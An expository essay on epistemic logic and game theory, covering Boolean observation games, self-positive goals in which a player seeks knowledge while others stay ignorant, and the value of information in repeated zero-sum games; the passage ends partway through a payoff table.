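# Self-positive goals in communication: seeking knowledge while wanting others to stay ignorant

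## Knowledge, ignorance and games of disclosure

A buyer negotiating over a house wants to find out the lowest price the seller would accept without the seller finding out the most she would pay. This is an epistemic goal, the term van der Hoek and Wooldridge use in *Tractable Multiagent Planning for Epistemic Goals* for a goal about what an agent or a group of agents knows. The buyer's goal is also self-positive, because she wants knowledge for herself. A self-positive goal may require others to stay ignorant, whereas a positive goal never requires anyone's ignorance. In *Boolean Observation Games*, van Ditmarsch and Simon (2024) study both kinds of goal in a theory of players who decide what to reveal and to whom.

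The subject draws on epistemic logic and game theory. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, gives an exact form to statements such as "the seller does not know her limit". Game theory studies choices whose results depend on the choices of others, including choices about what to disclose. Analysing the buyer's case requires both, because she and the seller each decide whether to reveal their limit to the other.

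### Two players and two coins

We can write out every situation in full if we replace prices, which can take many values, with coins, which have only two sides. Suppose that two players each shake a coin under a cup and look at it privately. We write p₁ for "player 1's coin shows heads" and p₂ for "player 2's coin shows heads". In the house sale, heads means that a side still has room to move on price, and tails means that it has none.

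The four possible situations are HH, HT, TH and TT, where the first letter is player 1's coin and the second is player 2's. Each player sees only their own coin, so player 1 cannot tell HH from HT or TH from TT, and player 2 cannot tell HH from TH or HT from TT. If a player truthfully shows their coin to the other, this changes as follows.

| Who reveals | Pairs player 1 cannot tell apart | Pairs player 2 cannot tell apart |
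|---|---|---|
| Nobody | HH and HT; TH and TT | HH and TH; HT and TT |
| Player 1 only | HH and HT; TH and TT | none |
| Player 2 only | none | HH and TH; HT and TT |
| Both | none | none |

A disclosure in the coin model leaves all four situations in place and changes only which of them each player can tell apart. In this respect it works like showing someone a card, and differs from an ordinary public statement. *Playing cards with Hintikka* (van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi, 2004) illustrates the difference with three players who each hold one of three cards (clubs, hearts and spades), so that six deals are possible. If Anne says aloud that she does not have hearts, the two deals in which she holds hearts are ruled out for everybody. If she instead shows her clubs card to Bill, while Cath sees that she is showing a card but cannot see its face, all six deals remain in the model. Bill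 can now tell all six apart. Cath still does not know whether Anne holds clubs or hearts, but she knows that Bill knows.

### Knowing, considering possible and knowing whether

The formula K₁p₂ means "player 1 knows that p₂". It is true in a situation if p₂ holds in every situation player 1 cannot tell apart from it. In HH, if nobody reveals anything, player 1 cannot rule out HT, where p₂ is false, so K₁p₂ is false even though player 2's coin shows heads.

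The formula K̂₁p₂ means "player 1 considers p₂ possible". It is true when p₂ holds in at least one situation that player 1 cannot rule out, and it is equivalent to ¬K₁¬p₂, where ¬ stands for "not". In HH, before any disclosure, K̂₁p₂ and K̂₁¬p₂ are both true because player 1 cannot tell which side the other coin shows.

If player 2 reveals his coin, K₁p₂ becomes true in HH. In HT it stays false, because nobody can know a falsehood, and K₁¬p₂ is true instead. Player 1 has learned what she wanted in both cases. We can express this with Kw₁p₂, "player 1 knows whether p₂", which abbreviates K₁p₂ ∨ K₁¬p₂, where ∨ stands for "or". Kw₁p₂ is true in all four situations after player 2's disclosure. More generally, van Ditmarsch and Simon (2022) prove in the first version of *Boolean Observation Games* that once it is settled who reveals what to whom, a formula made only of Kw statements, "not" and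 "or" has the same truth value in every situation.

The model sets strict conditions for knowledge, since what a player knows must be true and she must know both what she knows and what she doesn't. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that one may dispute these conditions; without the requirement of truth, for instance, the logic describes belief. The model also has no degrees of certainty, so a seller who is 99 per cent sure of the buyer's limit still counts as ignorant of it, which is a considerable simplification of real bargaining.

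The coin model also simplifies knowledge about knowledge. Kw₁Kw₂p₁ is always true in it, so player 1 always knows whether player 2 knows her coin. With more players, the same holds for bystanders, who see one player show a card to another but do not see its face. In real life, people often don't know what others know. Anne may know whether Bill passed an exam while Bill is unsure whether she knows, and van Ditmarsch and Simon use this case to mark the limits of their result. They also mention a weaker variant in which each player learns only what others have revealed to her and what she has revealed herself.

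Ignorance can hide in the notation. The formula ¬K̂₂¬p₁ contains two negations and a "considers possible", yet it means simply that player 2 knows p₁. To see whose ignorance a goal really requires, one pushes every negation inward until it stands directly before a basic fact. Logicians call the result negation normal form. For "player 2 does not know whether p₁" the steps are these, with ∧ for "and":

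1. ¬Kw₂p₁ is short for ¬(K₂p₁ ∨ K₂¬p₁).
2. To deny an "or" is to deny both parts, which gives ¬K₂p₁ ∧ ¬K₂¬p₁.
3. Not knowing something is the same as considering its opposite possible, which gives K̂₂¬p₁ ∧ K̂₂¬¬p₁.
4. The double negation cancels, and reordering gives K̂₂p₁ ∧ K̂₂¬p₁.

Player 2 is ignorant of the coin exactly when he considers both heads and tails possible. Every formula of the language can be rewritten in this way, because the same few replacements work at any depth of nesting.

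Suppose the buyer's only goal is ¬K₂p₁, that the seller not know that she has room to move. In normal form this is K̂₂¬p₁. If her coin shows tails, she meets this goal even if she shows him the coin, because he then knows that she has no room. If she wants him not to know either way, her goal is the stronger ¬Kw₂p₁. Her complete goal is to know whether he has room while he does not know whether she has, which in normal form is (K₁p₂ ∨ K₁¬p₂) ∧ K̂₂p₁ ∧ K̂₂¬p₁. This goal is self-positive because each K in it belongs to player 1 and each K̂ to player 2.

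### The observation game

A Boolean observation game, or observation game for short, generalises the two coins. It has a finite set of players, each with a set of true-or-false variables and a goal formula. Each variable belongs to exactly one player. Only she sees its value, and nobody can change it. A player's strategy is her choice of which variables to show each opponent, and she may show different variables to different opponents. With one coin and one opponent, she has two strategies, to reveal or to hide. With three variables and two opponents, she has 2⁶, or 64.

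Players can disclose only the true values of variables. A player with two coins can show one or both, but cannot announce that at least one of them shows heads. All players choose at the same time, so nobody can see what the others have revealed before deciding. Van Ditmarsch and Simon illustrate this with closed envelopes. Each player prepares one for every other player, with a note on the outside saying which variables the contents concern. The players exchange the envelopes only once all of them are on the table. Everyone can read the notes, so everyone learns who has told whom about which variables.

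After the disclosures, a player gets 1 if their goal formula is true and 0 if it is false. The goals of different players may conflict, coincide or have little to do with each other.

A player can win without knowing it. Suppose player 1 wants player 2 to learn how her coin landed if his own shows heads, and to stay ignorant of it if his shows tails. If player 2 keeps silent, player 1 has won or lost but cannot tell which. *What will they say?* (Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch, 2010) covers related games with the same feature and assumes an oracle that announces the result.

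### Weak dominance and Nash equilibrium

If both sides of the house sale have the buyer's kind of goal, player 1 wants Kw₁p₂ ∧ ¬Kw₂p₁ and player 2 wants Kw₂p₁ ∧ ¬Kw₁p₂. Each player has two strategies, so the game fits in a table of four cells. The first number in each cell is player 1's result and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2 hides | Player 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hides** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
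| **Player 1 reveals** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is weakly dominant if it is at least as good for its player as any other, whatever the other players do. Comparing the two rows column by column shows that hiding is weakly dominant for player 1. If player 2 hides his coin, she gets 0 either way, because she does not learn it. If he reveals it, she gets 1 by hiding and 0 by revealing. By symmetry, hiding is weakly dominant for player 2 too. Some game theorists also require the strategy to be strictly better in at least one case. Neither paper does, but hiding meets that condition here.

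A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Both players revealing is not an equilibrium, since player 1 could switch to hiding and win. The other three combinations are all equilibria. If player 1 hides and player 2 reveals, player 1 wins, and player 2 would get 0 with either strategy. If both hide, both lose, but neither can do better alone, because each needs to see the other's coin and only the other can show it. An outcome can therefore be stable even when no player is content with it. A combination of weakly dominant strategies is always an equilibrium, but the two equilibria with a single winner each include a strategy that is not dominant.

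Milder goals change the outcome. In an example from Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch, Ann and Bill each hold a private fact. Ann does not want Bill to learn hers unless she learns his, and Bill likewise does not want Ann to learn his unless he learns hers. If both speak or both keep silent, both win. If only one speaks, the speaker loses and the other wins. Silence is weakly dominant for both, but the game has two equilibria, one in which both disclose and one in which neither does.

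Some goals leave no equilibrium among these simple choices. In an example from van Ditmarsch and Simon, one player, Odd, wins if exactly one of the two learns the other's coin, and the other player, Even, wins if both do or neither does. If both hide their coins, Odd gains by revealing. Even then gains by revealing too, after which Odd gains by hiding again, and then so does Even. In every combination of choices, one player has a reason to switch.

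In all three examples, the same table applies to HH, HT, TH and TT because the goals consist of Kw statements. With a goal such as K₁p₂, the table depends on the coins. If player 2's coin shows tails, player 1 loses in every cell, and she cannot know before play whether she faces that table. Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch likewise note that, in their own games, a Nash equilibrium presupposes that the players know which game they are in. The solution is to evaluate whole plans, called uniform strategies, which prescribe the same disclosure in all situations a player cannot tell apart.

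### Where the model comes from

In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka interpreted the logic of knowledge in terms of situations that an agent cannot distinguish, and K and K̂ still have that meaning. His logic described what agents know at a given moment. Jan Plaza's "Logics of public communications" (1989) added the act of informing to the formal language, so that a formula could state what agents know after a truth has become public. *To Be Announced* (van Ditmarsch, 2020) reports that this somewhat informal publication grew in importance over the years. Harrenstein, van der Hoek, Meyer and Witteveen introduced Boolean games in 2001. These games have a compact format in which each player sets the values of her own variables and has a formula as her goal. The original games had two players with opposed interests, but *Boolean games revisited* (Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and colleagues) removed that restriction.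 Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch then made informing a strategic choice. In their public announcement games, a player may announce any formula that she knows to be true, but everybody hears it. Epistemic Boolean games brought knowledge into the goals of Boolean games. In *Boolean Games with Epistemic Goals* (Ågotnes, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2013), players still set the values of variables, and the game fixes what each of them can see of the result. *Epistemic Boolean Games Based on a Logic of Visibility and Control* (Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, 2016) also lets players control who sees what, by treating "player 1 sees p" as one more variable to set. Observation games keep the compact format of Boolean games, but the facts are unchangeable and initially unknown to the other players, as in public announcement games. Players can no longer announce complex formulas, but they can tell one listener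 something without telling the rest.

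## What makes a goal positive or self-positive

In the house sale, the buyer's goal is self-positive because, in normal form, each K belongs to her and each K̂ to the seller. This is easy to check when every operator stands directly before a fact. But the buyer may also hope that the seller does not realise how much she knows about him, which places a statement about her knowledge inside a statement about the seller's knowledge. To cover such goals, van Ditmarsch and Simon define both classes by a grammar, a short list of rules for building formulas. A goal belongs to a class if it can be built using that class's rules.

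### The grammar of positive goals

A positive formula α can take any of the following forms, which the vertical bars separate:

α ::= pᵢ | ¬pᵢ | α ∧ α | α ∨ α | Kᵢα

Wherever α appears on the right, we may insert any formula that the rules have already produced. The letter i stands for any player.

The forms pᵢ and ¬pᵢ are the basic facts and their negations. Players cannot change facts in an observation game, so they cannot influence a goal that consists of a fact alone. Facts are more useful as conditions. If player 1 wants to know about player 2's coin only if it shows heads, her goal is p₂ → K₁p₂, or ¬p₂ ∨ K₁p₂ in normal form.

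The forms α ∧ α and α ∨ α join two positive formulas. Knowing whether p₂ is true requires the "or", as in K₁p₂ ∨ K₁¬p₂. The second half, K₁¬p₂, is still positive because its negation applies to a fact, and player 1 still knows that the coin shows tails.

Kᵢα means "player i knows that α", where α is a positive formula. Since i can be any player, a wish to inform somebody is as positive as a wish to find something out. Applying the rule repeatedly gives formulas such as K₁K₂p₁, "player 1 knows that player 2 knows p₁". Computer networks rely on this kind of nested knowledge. In the alternating bit protocol, a method for sending messages over an unreliable connection, the two sides build up successive acknowledgements, and acknowledging something means knowing it, as van Ditmarsch, French and Hales point out in *Positive Announcements* (2018). A sender who waits for an acknowledgement wants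 to know that the receiver knows the message.

No rule produces K̂ or puts a negation before K, so a positive goal can't require that somebody not know something. K is about all the situations a player cannot rule out, and K̂ is about some of them, so positive formulas use only "all". Van Ditmarsch and colleagues therefore match these formulas with the universal fragment of first-order logic, the part that uses "all" but not "some".

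### The grammar of self-positive goals

A self-positive goal always has an owner. If j is the owner and k is any other player, the grammar in the published paper by van Ditmarsch and Simon is:

αⱼ ::= pᵢ | ¬pᵢ | αⱼ ∧ αⱼ | αⱼ ∨ αⱼ | Kⱼαⱼ | Kₖαⱼ | K̂ₖαⱼ

The self-positive grammar treats facts, "and" and "or" the same way as the positive grammar. It replaces Kᵢα with Kⱼαⱼ for the owner's knowledge and Kₖαⱼ for everyone else's. The only addition is K̂ₖαⱼ, which means "another player considers αⱼ possible". Player 1 can now want player 2 not to know whether her coin shows heads, because the grammar allows K̂₂p₁ ∧ K̂₂¬p₁. The full language of normal forms has one more rule, which produces K̂ⱼαⱼ, meaning "the owner considers αⱼ possible". A self-positive goal is any formula in that language built without this rule.

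The subscript j on each α means that the formula after an operator must obey the same rules for the same owner. Player 1's goal may contain K₁K̂₂p₁, "I know that he cannot rule out heads". It may also contain K̂₂K₁p₂, "he cannot rule out that I know his coin shows heads", which would suit a buyer who wants the seller to suspect she has discovered his secret. It may not contain K₂K̂₁p₂, because player 1's own operator K̂₁ is not allowed even inside player 2's K₂.

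A formula can be self-positive for one player and not for another. K̂₁p₂ fits the grammar as player 2's goal, since he wants player 1 not to know that player 2's coin shows tails, but it does not fit as player 1's own goal. Van Ditmarsch and Simon collect the formulas for all players into a single set, and anyone who looked only at that set would accept K̂₁p₂ as a goal for either player. We therefore have to read the definition together with their remark that αⱼ is the goal for player j.

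Every positive goal is self-positive, no matter which agent owns it. Conversely, a formula that is self-positive for every agent is positive, because it cannot contain any agent's K̂.

### Eight goals sorted

The table applies both grammars to eight goals, all of which belong to player 1.

| Goal of player 1 | Meaning | Positive? | Self-positive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kw₁p₂ | She knows whether p₂ | Yes | Yes | The normal form K₁p₂ ∨ K₁¬p₂ has no K̂ |
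| Kw₁p₂ ∧ Kw₂p₁ | Each knows the other's coin | Yes | Yes | It asks for knowledge on both sides |
| Kw₁p₂ ∧ ¬Kw₂p₁ | She knows his coin and he does not know hers | No | Yes | ¬Kw₂p₁ becomes K̂₂p₁ ∧ K̂₂¬p₁, and both K̂ are his |
| Kw₂p₁ → Kw₁p₂ | He learns her coin only if she learns his | No | Yes | The normal form contains K̂₂ but not K̂₁ |
| Kw₁p₂ ↔ Kw₂p₁ | Both learn the other's coin or neither does | No | No | The "neither" case contains K̂₁p₂ ∧ K̂₁¬p₂ |
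| ¬Kw₃p₂ | Player 3 does not know player 2's coin | No | Yes by the grammar, no on a narrower reading | Both K̂ belong to player 3, but the coin is not player 1's |
| K₂¬K₁p₂ | He knows that she does not know p₂ | No | No | It becomes K₂K̂₁¬p₂ |
| K₁p₂ ∧ ¬K₂K₁p₂ | She knows p₂ and he does not know that she knows | No | No | ¬K₂K₁p₂ becomes K̂₂K̂₁¬p₂ |

The buyer's goal is Kw₁p₂ ∧ ¬Kw₂p₁. Ann's goal in her game with Bill is Kw₂p₁ → Kw₁p₂. Her wish for Bill's ignorance is hard to see in this form, but "if A then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so her goal can be rewritten as ¬Kw₂p₁ ∨ Kw₁p₂. The negation before Kw₂p₁ then turns into K̂₂.

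Whether such a goal is self-positive depends on the direction of the arrow. Suppose Ann were scrupulous and wanted Bill to learn her fact if she learned his, which is Kw₁p₂ → Kw₂p₁. This goal is not self-positive, because the negation now applies to her own knowledge. She could achieve it by learning nothing. Even's goal in the game of Odd and Even, Kw₁p₂ ↔ Kw₂p₁, combines both directions, so it is not self-positive either.

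### Goals that learning can spoil

Whether a formula fits either grammar depends on how it is written, so one formula may fit while an equivalent one does not. For example, K̂₁K₁p₂ ("player 1 considers it possible that she knows p₂") begins with the forbidden K̂₁. But a player in this logic always knows whether she knows something, so the formula is equivalent to K₁p₂, which is positive. A fairer test is whether any equivalent formula fits the grammar.

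In the observation game, we can often answer this by asking what happens if the owner learns more. Suppose that player 1's goal is true after a certain set of disclosures. Now add one disclosure to player 1 and leave everything else alone. If the goal is self-positive, it stays true, and we can check this rule by rule:

- The facts are the same as before, and "and" and "or" only combine parts that remain true.
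- K₁α now covers fewer situations than before, so the extra information cannot make it false.
- The other players cannot rule out any situation that they could not rule out before, nor can they rule out fewer. Their K and K̂ therefore range over the same situations, and the same reasoning applies to the formulas inside.

If extra information can make player 1's goal false, the goal cannot be rewritten as a self-positive one. Even's goal, for example, is true when both players hide their coins but becomes false if someone shows player 1 the other coin. The buyer's goal is different, because nothing she learns about the seller's coin can make him better informed about hers.

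### Knowing something in secret

A buyer may want to know that the seller would accept a lower price, without the seller knowing that she knows. In the coin model, her goal is K₁p₂ ∧ ¬K₂K₁p₂. Pushing the negation inward turns the second conjunct into K̂₂¬K₁p₂ and then into K̂₂K̂₁¬p₂.

The result contains K̂₁, so the goal does not fit the self-positive grammar. Yet the buyer does not want to be ignorant, and the first half of her goal, K₁p₂, requires her to know p₂. The K̂₁ describes what she would consider possible in another situation that the seller cannot rule out.

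The prose accompanying the grammar seems to allow more goals than the grammar does. Van Ditmarsch and Simon explain that other players may "remain ignorant of j's knowledge", where j is the owner. The most natural reading of this allows the secretive buyer's goal. The prose and the grammar agree only if "j's knowledge" means the facts that j knows, such as how her own coin landed, and not her state of knowing them. The goal that player 2 not know p₁ can be written as K̂₂¬p₁, which fits the rules.

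This problem arises even when player 1 only wants player 2 not to know whether she knows p₂. Player 2 must then consider it possible that she knows p₂, written K̂₂K₁p₂, and also possible that she doesn't, written K̂₂K̂₁¬p₂. The grammar allows the first formula but not the second.

Van Ditmarsch and Simon themselves mention one exclusion. The owner's goal cannot be for others to know of her ignorance, as in K₂¬K₁p₂, although people sometimes have reason to want this, for instance when a secret is dangerous to know. This exclusion is easy to defend because nobody can know a falsehood, so K₂¬K₁p₂ can hold only if player 1 really does not know p₂. The goal therefore always restricts her own knowledge, whereas ¬K₂K₁p₂ can hold whether or not she knows p₂.

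In the observation game, however, ¬K₂K₁p₂ does include such a demand. Player 1 can learn how player 2's coin landed only if he shows it to her, and he then knows both that he has shown it and which side is up. So whenever K₁p₂ is true, K₂K₁p₂ is true too. This makes K₁p₂ ∧ ¬K₂K₁p₂ a contradiction and ¬K₂K₁p₂ equivalent to ¬K₁p₂. If the coin shows heads, player 1 can keep player 2 from knowing that she knows it only by not knowing it herself. The learning test confirms that ¬K₂K₁p₂ is a wish for her own ignorance, because when the coin shows heads, the goal is true while he hides it and false once he reveals it. The grammar therefore classifies ¬K₂K₁p₂ correctly within the game.

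With three players, a formula of the same form can become true. Suppose player 3's coin shows heads and he shows it to player 1 alone. Player 2 watches but cannot see the face, so he considers tails possible. He therefore does not know that player 1 knows p₃, so K₁p₃ ∧ ¬K₂K₁p₃ is true. But like Cath in the card example, he knows that player 1 has seen the face, and the only thing he doesn't know is which face it is. In the observation game, this goal is equivalent to K₁p₃ ∧ K̂₂¬p₃, "I know that player 3's coin shows heads and player 2 does not", which contains no K̂₁ and so fits the self-positive grammar.

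Allowing secrets about who knows what requires changing what players can see. Van Ditmarsch and Simon's weaker variant does this by letting players notice only the disclosures they make or receive. If player 1 shows one variable to player 2 and another to player 3, player 2 considers it possible that player 3 has learned nothing. The drawback is that the model becomes much larger, because it has to include every combination of disclosures as well as every way the coins may have landed. For three players with one coin each, there are 8 ways for the coins to land and 64 combinations of disclosures, which makes 512 situations instead of 8. Van Ditmarsch and Simon also expected less interesting results from this variant, because its players remain far more ignorant of one another.

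Even this variant doesn't accommodate the secretive buyer. Players can reveal only their own variables, so she can learn what the seller's coin shows only from him, and he always knows what he has shown her. To learn it secretly, she would need some way to peek at the coin.

If we did allow peeking, her goal would still differ from ordinary self-positive goals. When the seller openly shows her a coin she has already secretly seen, she loses no information, but her goal becomes false because he now knows that she knows. We could add a rule to the grammar so that secret knowledge counts as self-positive, but then extra information could make a self-positive goal false, depending on how its owner got it.

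### Facts that belong to someone else

A man who hopes his sister will keep her divorce from their mother wants one person to stay ignorant of another's affairs. In the coin model, this is player 1's goal ¬Kw₃p₂, whose normal form is K̂₃p₂ ∧ K̂₃¬p₂. Whether this goal is self-positive depends on how we read the definition.

On the broad reading, the owner may want other players to be ignorant of anything at all. The grammar supports this reading, since the fact after K̂ₖ can belong to any player. The paper's introduction also supports it, since van Ditmarsch and Simon describe self-positive goals there as those where you may want to keep others ignorant but not yourself.

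On the narrow reading, the owner may want others to be ignorant only of her own variables. The phrase "ignorant of j's knowledge" supports this reading, because at the start of the game a player knows the values of only her own variables.

The two readings differ in how much control a player has over the facts she wants to keep from others. If player 1 wants player 3 not to learn her own coin, she can hide it, and no other player can reveal it. If she wants him not to learn player 2's coin, she has to hope that player 2, the only player who can show it to him, keeps quiet. On the narrow reading, therefore, a player can always withhold the facts she wants to keep from others.

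Some practical cases seem to call for the broad reading. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe a form of cryptography in which two card players try to learn the whole deal from each other's messages, while an eavesdropper must not learn any card other than her own. If we represent each hand by a coin and call the eavesdropper player 3, both partners have the goal Kw₁p₂ ∧ Kw₂p₁ ∧ ¬Kw₃p₁ ∧ ¬Kw₃p₂. The last two parts concern both partners' coins, so on the narrow reading this goal is not self-positive for either partner.

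We could repair this by making each partner responsible for one coin. Player 1's goal would contain only ¬Kw₃p₁, and player 2's only ¬Kw₃p₂. If both succeed, the eavesdropper is as ignorant as before. But player 1 would still succeed if her partner revealed his coin to the eavesdropper, which she does not want. The broad reading is closer both to the published grammar and to what such partners want.

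### How typical self-positive goals are

Van Ditmarsch and Simon write that self-positive goals seem more common in communicative scenarios than merely positive ones. It also seems fairly typical to them to want others to remain ignorant, even when you want only factual knowledge for yourself. They base both impressions on general experience and do not count or sample scenarios.

Every positive goal is also self-positive, so self-positive goals must cover at least as many scenarios as positive goals do. The open question is how often people who want to know something also want others not to know something. Van Ditmarsch and Simon give the example of a bank that texts a customer a code to confirm a transfer. The customer and the bank want to share the code without an eavesdropper getting it.

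Van Ditmarsch and colleagues support the claim with examples of protocols, which are fixed procedures for exchanging messages. They note that in many protocols the messages convey only that somebody knows a fact, but the protocol must also keep somebody ignorant. One of their examples is the problem of the dining cryptographers, who want to find out whether one of them has paid for the meal without finding out who. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each diner then announces a bit, a 0 or a 1, that depends on the coins and on whether she paid. The aim is not positive, even though all these announcements are, because a diner who has paid wants the others not to know that she did.

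Designers might prefer to keep ignorance out of the messages because knowledge of a basic fact is stable and easy to verify, for example by witnessing the communication. To verify that somebody does not know a fact, one must assume that there is no private channel or secret message. A person with a self-positive goal will often face this difficulty, because she can confirm what she has learned more easily than she can confirm that others are still ignorant. This difficulty disappears in the observation game, where no disclosure goes unnoticed.

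Other protocols need only positive goals. The alternating bit protocol and TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data on the internet, are designed to make sure messages arrive, and van Ditmarsch and colleagues note that ignorance doesn't matter in either.

Some natural goals belong to neither class, including those in the two games that open van Ditmarsch and Simon's paper. One is the game of Odd and Even. The other concerns Tony and Maria, who each know their own feelings but not the other's, and who share a goal that specifies who should know what in each case. If only one of them loves the other, the one who is loved must not know it. The shared goal is therefore not self-positive for either of them, since each would in one case have to stay ignorant of the other's feelings.

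## Why another agent's ignorance can be worth having

In an observation game, each player simply has a goal about who should know what. Outside such games, people usually want someone to stay ignorant because of what he would do with the knowledge. The house buyer would not mind the seller knowing her limit if he could not use it to hold out for a higher price. We can therefore derive the wish for another's ignorance from payoffs. The value to one player of another's ignorance of a fact is her payoff when he does not know it minus her payoff when he does.

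### A game with opposed interests

The derivation is easiest in a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler introduced repeated games whose players know different things about the game. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2008) presents a standard example, which we first consider for a single round.

A fair coin decides between two states, a and b. Player 1 chooses Top or Bottom, and at the same time player 2 chooses Left or Right. Player 2 then pays player 1 the amount in the table.

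| | State a, Left | State a, Right | State b, Left | State b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of a zero-sum game is the highest average payment that player 1 can guarantee herself, which is also the lowest average that player 2 can hold her to. Both players may choose at random. In this game, the value depends on who has seen the coin.

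If nobody has seen the state, Top against Left gives player 1 an average payoff of 1/2, because she wins only in state a. Bottom against Right also gives her 1/2. If she chooses Top or Bottom with equal probability, she gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 against either Left or Right. If player 2 chooses Left or Right with equal probability, player 1 gets 1/4 from either row. The value of the game is therefore 1/4.

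If only player 1 has seen the coin, she can play Top in a and Bottom in b. She then wins in state a against Left and in state b against Right, which secures her 1/2. The value is exactly 1/2, because player 2 can choose between Left and Right at random, and then even the correct row wins only half the time.

If player 2 has seen the coin, he plays Right in a and Left in b. Every payment in those columns is 0, so the value is 0 whether or not player 1 has seen it too.

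| | Player 2 does not know the state | Player 2 knows the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does not know the state** | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Player 1 knows the state** | 1/2 | 0 |

Player 1 does best when she knows the state and player 2 does not, the same combination the house buyer wants. Player 2's ignorance is worth 1/2 to her if she knows the state and 1/4 if she doesn't. Her own knowledge is worth 1/4 if he is ignorant and nothing if he knows. Suppose the coin is hers, as in the observation game, so that only she can show it to him. She gets 1/2 if she hides it and 0 if she reveals it, so she has a reason to adopt the goal ¬Kw₂p₁.

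Unlike the secretive buyer, however, player 1 has no reason to hide that she knows the state. We assumed that player 2 knows she has seen the coin, and he still cannot hold her below 1/2. If he believed that nobody had seen it, he would choose at random, which is what he does anyway.

### Why knowledge never hurts in a zero-sum game

In any zero-sum game, as in this example, a player never loses by having more information and never gains when her opponent has more.

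This is because a player can ignore information, so new information adds strategies to player 1's list and removes none. Player 2 may realise that she is better informed and change his play, but she can still secure her old value. A strategy that guaranteed her 1/4 before did so against everything he could do, including his new play. The same argument holds for player 2, and since his gains are her losses, extra information for him can only lower her result or leave it unchanged.

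This reasoning holds only when the players' interests are opposed. In other games, Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault point out in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures* (2021), better information may worsen a player's strategic position. A player in such a game may receive more than she can guarantee herself, and she can lose the surplus if others react to what she knows.

The rule covers changes in one player's information, but sometimes we want to compare two situations that differ in what both players know. Peski (2008), in *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games*, found the exact condition for making this comparison, which solved a problem that Gossner and Mertens had left open. The condition uses garbling, which means replacing a player's signal with another one, chosen by a random procedure that depends only on the original signal. She can never learn more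 from the garbled signal than from the original.

Call the two situations u and v. Player 1 does at least as well in u as in v in every zero-sum game exactly when we can garble her information in u, and player 2's information in v, so that the two situations become identical. One direction of the proof takes two steps:

1. Garbling player 1's information cannot help her, so u is at least as good for her as the identical situation that results.
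2. Garbling player 2's information cannot hurt her, so that situation is at least as good for her as v.

For instance, suppose only player 1 knows the state in u and only player 2 knows it in v. If we garble the informed player's signal in each situation until it is worthless, nobody knows the state in either. Player 1 therefore does at least as well in u as in v in any zero-sum game.

Whether player 1 prefers "both know" or "neither knows" depends on the game. In the game above, she prefers that neither know, since she gets 1/4 instead of 0. In another of Renault's examples, she prefers that both know. She loses one unit if the players choose Bottom and Right in state a, or Top and Left in state b, and otherwise nobody loses anything. If neither player knows the state, she loses 1/4 on average. If she knows it, she can always avoid the loss by playing Top in a and Bottom in b, even if player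 2 knows it too, so his ignorance is then worth nothing to her.

Gossner and Mertens (2020), in *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that any two information schemes that are not informationally equivalent give different values in some zero-sum game. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* contains a kind of converse to the rule that knowing more never hurts a player in these games. If a function never gives a player less for knowing more, and meets a technical condition called concavity, it is the value function of some zero-sum game. Opposed interests therefore ensure that knowing more never hurts a player, but leave almost entirely open how much it helps.

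### Using a secret reveals it

In a single round, player 1 can use her knowledge freely because the game ends before player 2 can react. Now suppose the coin decides the state once and the players repeat the game in that state. After each round they see each other's choices but not the payments, and they care about their long-run average payment.

If player 1 plays Top in a and Bottom in b, player 2 can work out the state from her first move and hold her payoff to zero from the second round on. Over T rounds, this strategy guarantees her an average payoff of only 1/(2T), which is 0.005 for 100 rounds.

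She can instead ignore what she knows and choose at random in every round. Player 2 then learns nothing from her moves, and she gets 1/4 per round, as if nobody had seen the coin. If both players know which round is the last, she can do a little better by using her knowledge only in that round. In a game of two rounds this gives her 1/4 and then 1/2, an average of 3/8, and no other plan guarantees more. But the more rounds there are, the less the last one raises the average.

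She might also try to use her knowledge a little at a time. Let q be the probability that player 2 assigns to state a. In a round in which player 1 ignores the state, she can secure q(1 − q). If she plays Top with probability x, she gets xq against Left and (1 − x)(1 − q) against Right, and these are equal when x = 1 − q. This payoff is 1/4 at q = 1/2 and falls towards 0 as player 2 becomes more certain of the state. If her early moves shift q to 3/4 or 1/4, she can then secure only 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 per round without revealing more.

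She also cannot keep revealing a little more forever. Player 2's belief q tomorrow must on average equal his belief today, and q must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how much it can move. Renault proves a bound which implies that over 100 rounds her moves can shift q by at most 0.05 per round on average. This limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. In the long run she therefore plays almost as if she did not know the state, and the value of the endlessly repeated game is 1/4.

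Player 1 now gains nothing from her knowledge, since she would also get 1/4 if nobody had seen the coin. She still gains 1/4 from Player 2's ignorance, because she would get 0 if he knew the state.

Let u(q) be the most the informed player can guarantee in one round while ignoring her knowledge. Aumann and Maschler's general theorem gives her long-run value as the smallest concave function that nowhere lies below u. A function is concave if no straight line between two points on its graph runs above the graph. In our game u(q) = q(1 − q) is concave, so she can gain nothing by revealing information. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) extend part of the theorem to games in which the players care about something other than the long-run average, provided that no finite number of early rounds affects it. The informed player can still guarantee the same amount in these games, but her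 opponent may be unable to hold her to it, so the game may have no value.

When u is not concave, the informed player can gain by revealing part of what she knows. In a third example from Renault, player 2 chooses among three columns, and the players again repeat the game in one state.

| | a, Left | a, Middle | a, Right | b, Left | b, Middle | b, Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
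| **Bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

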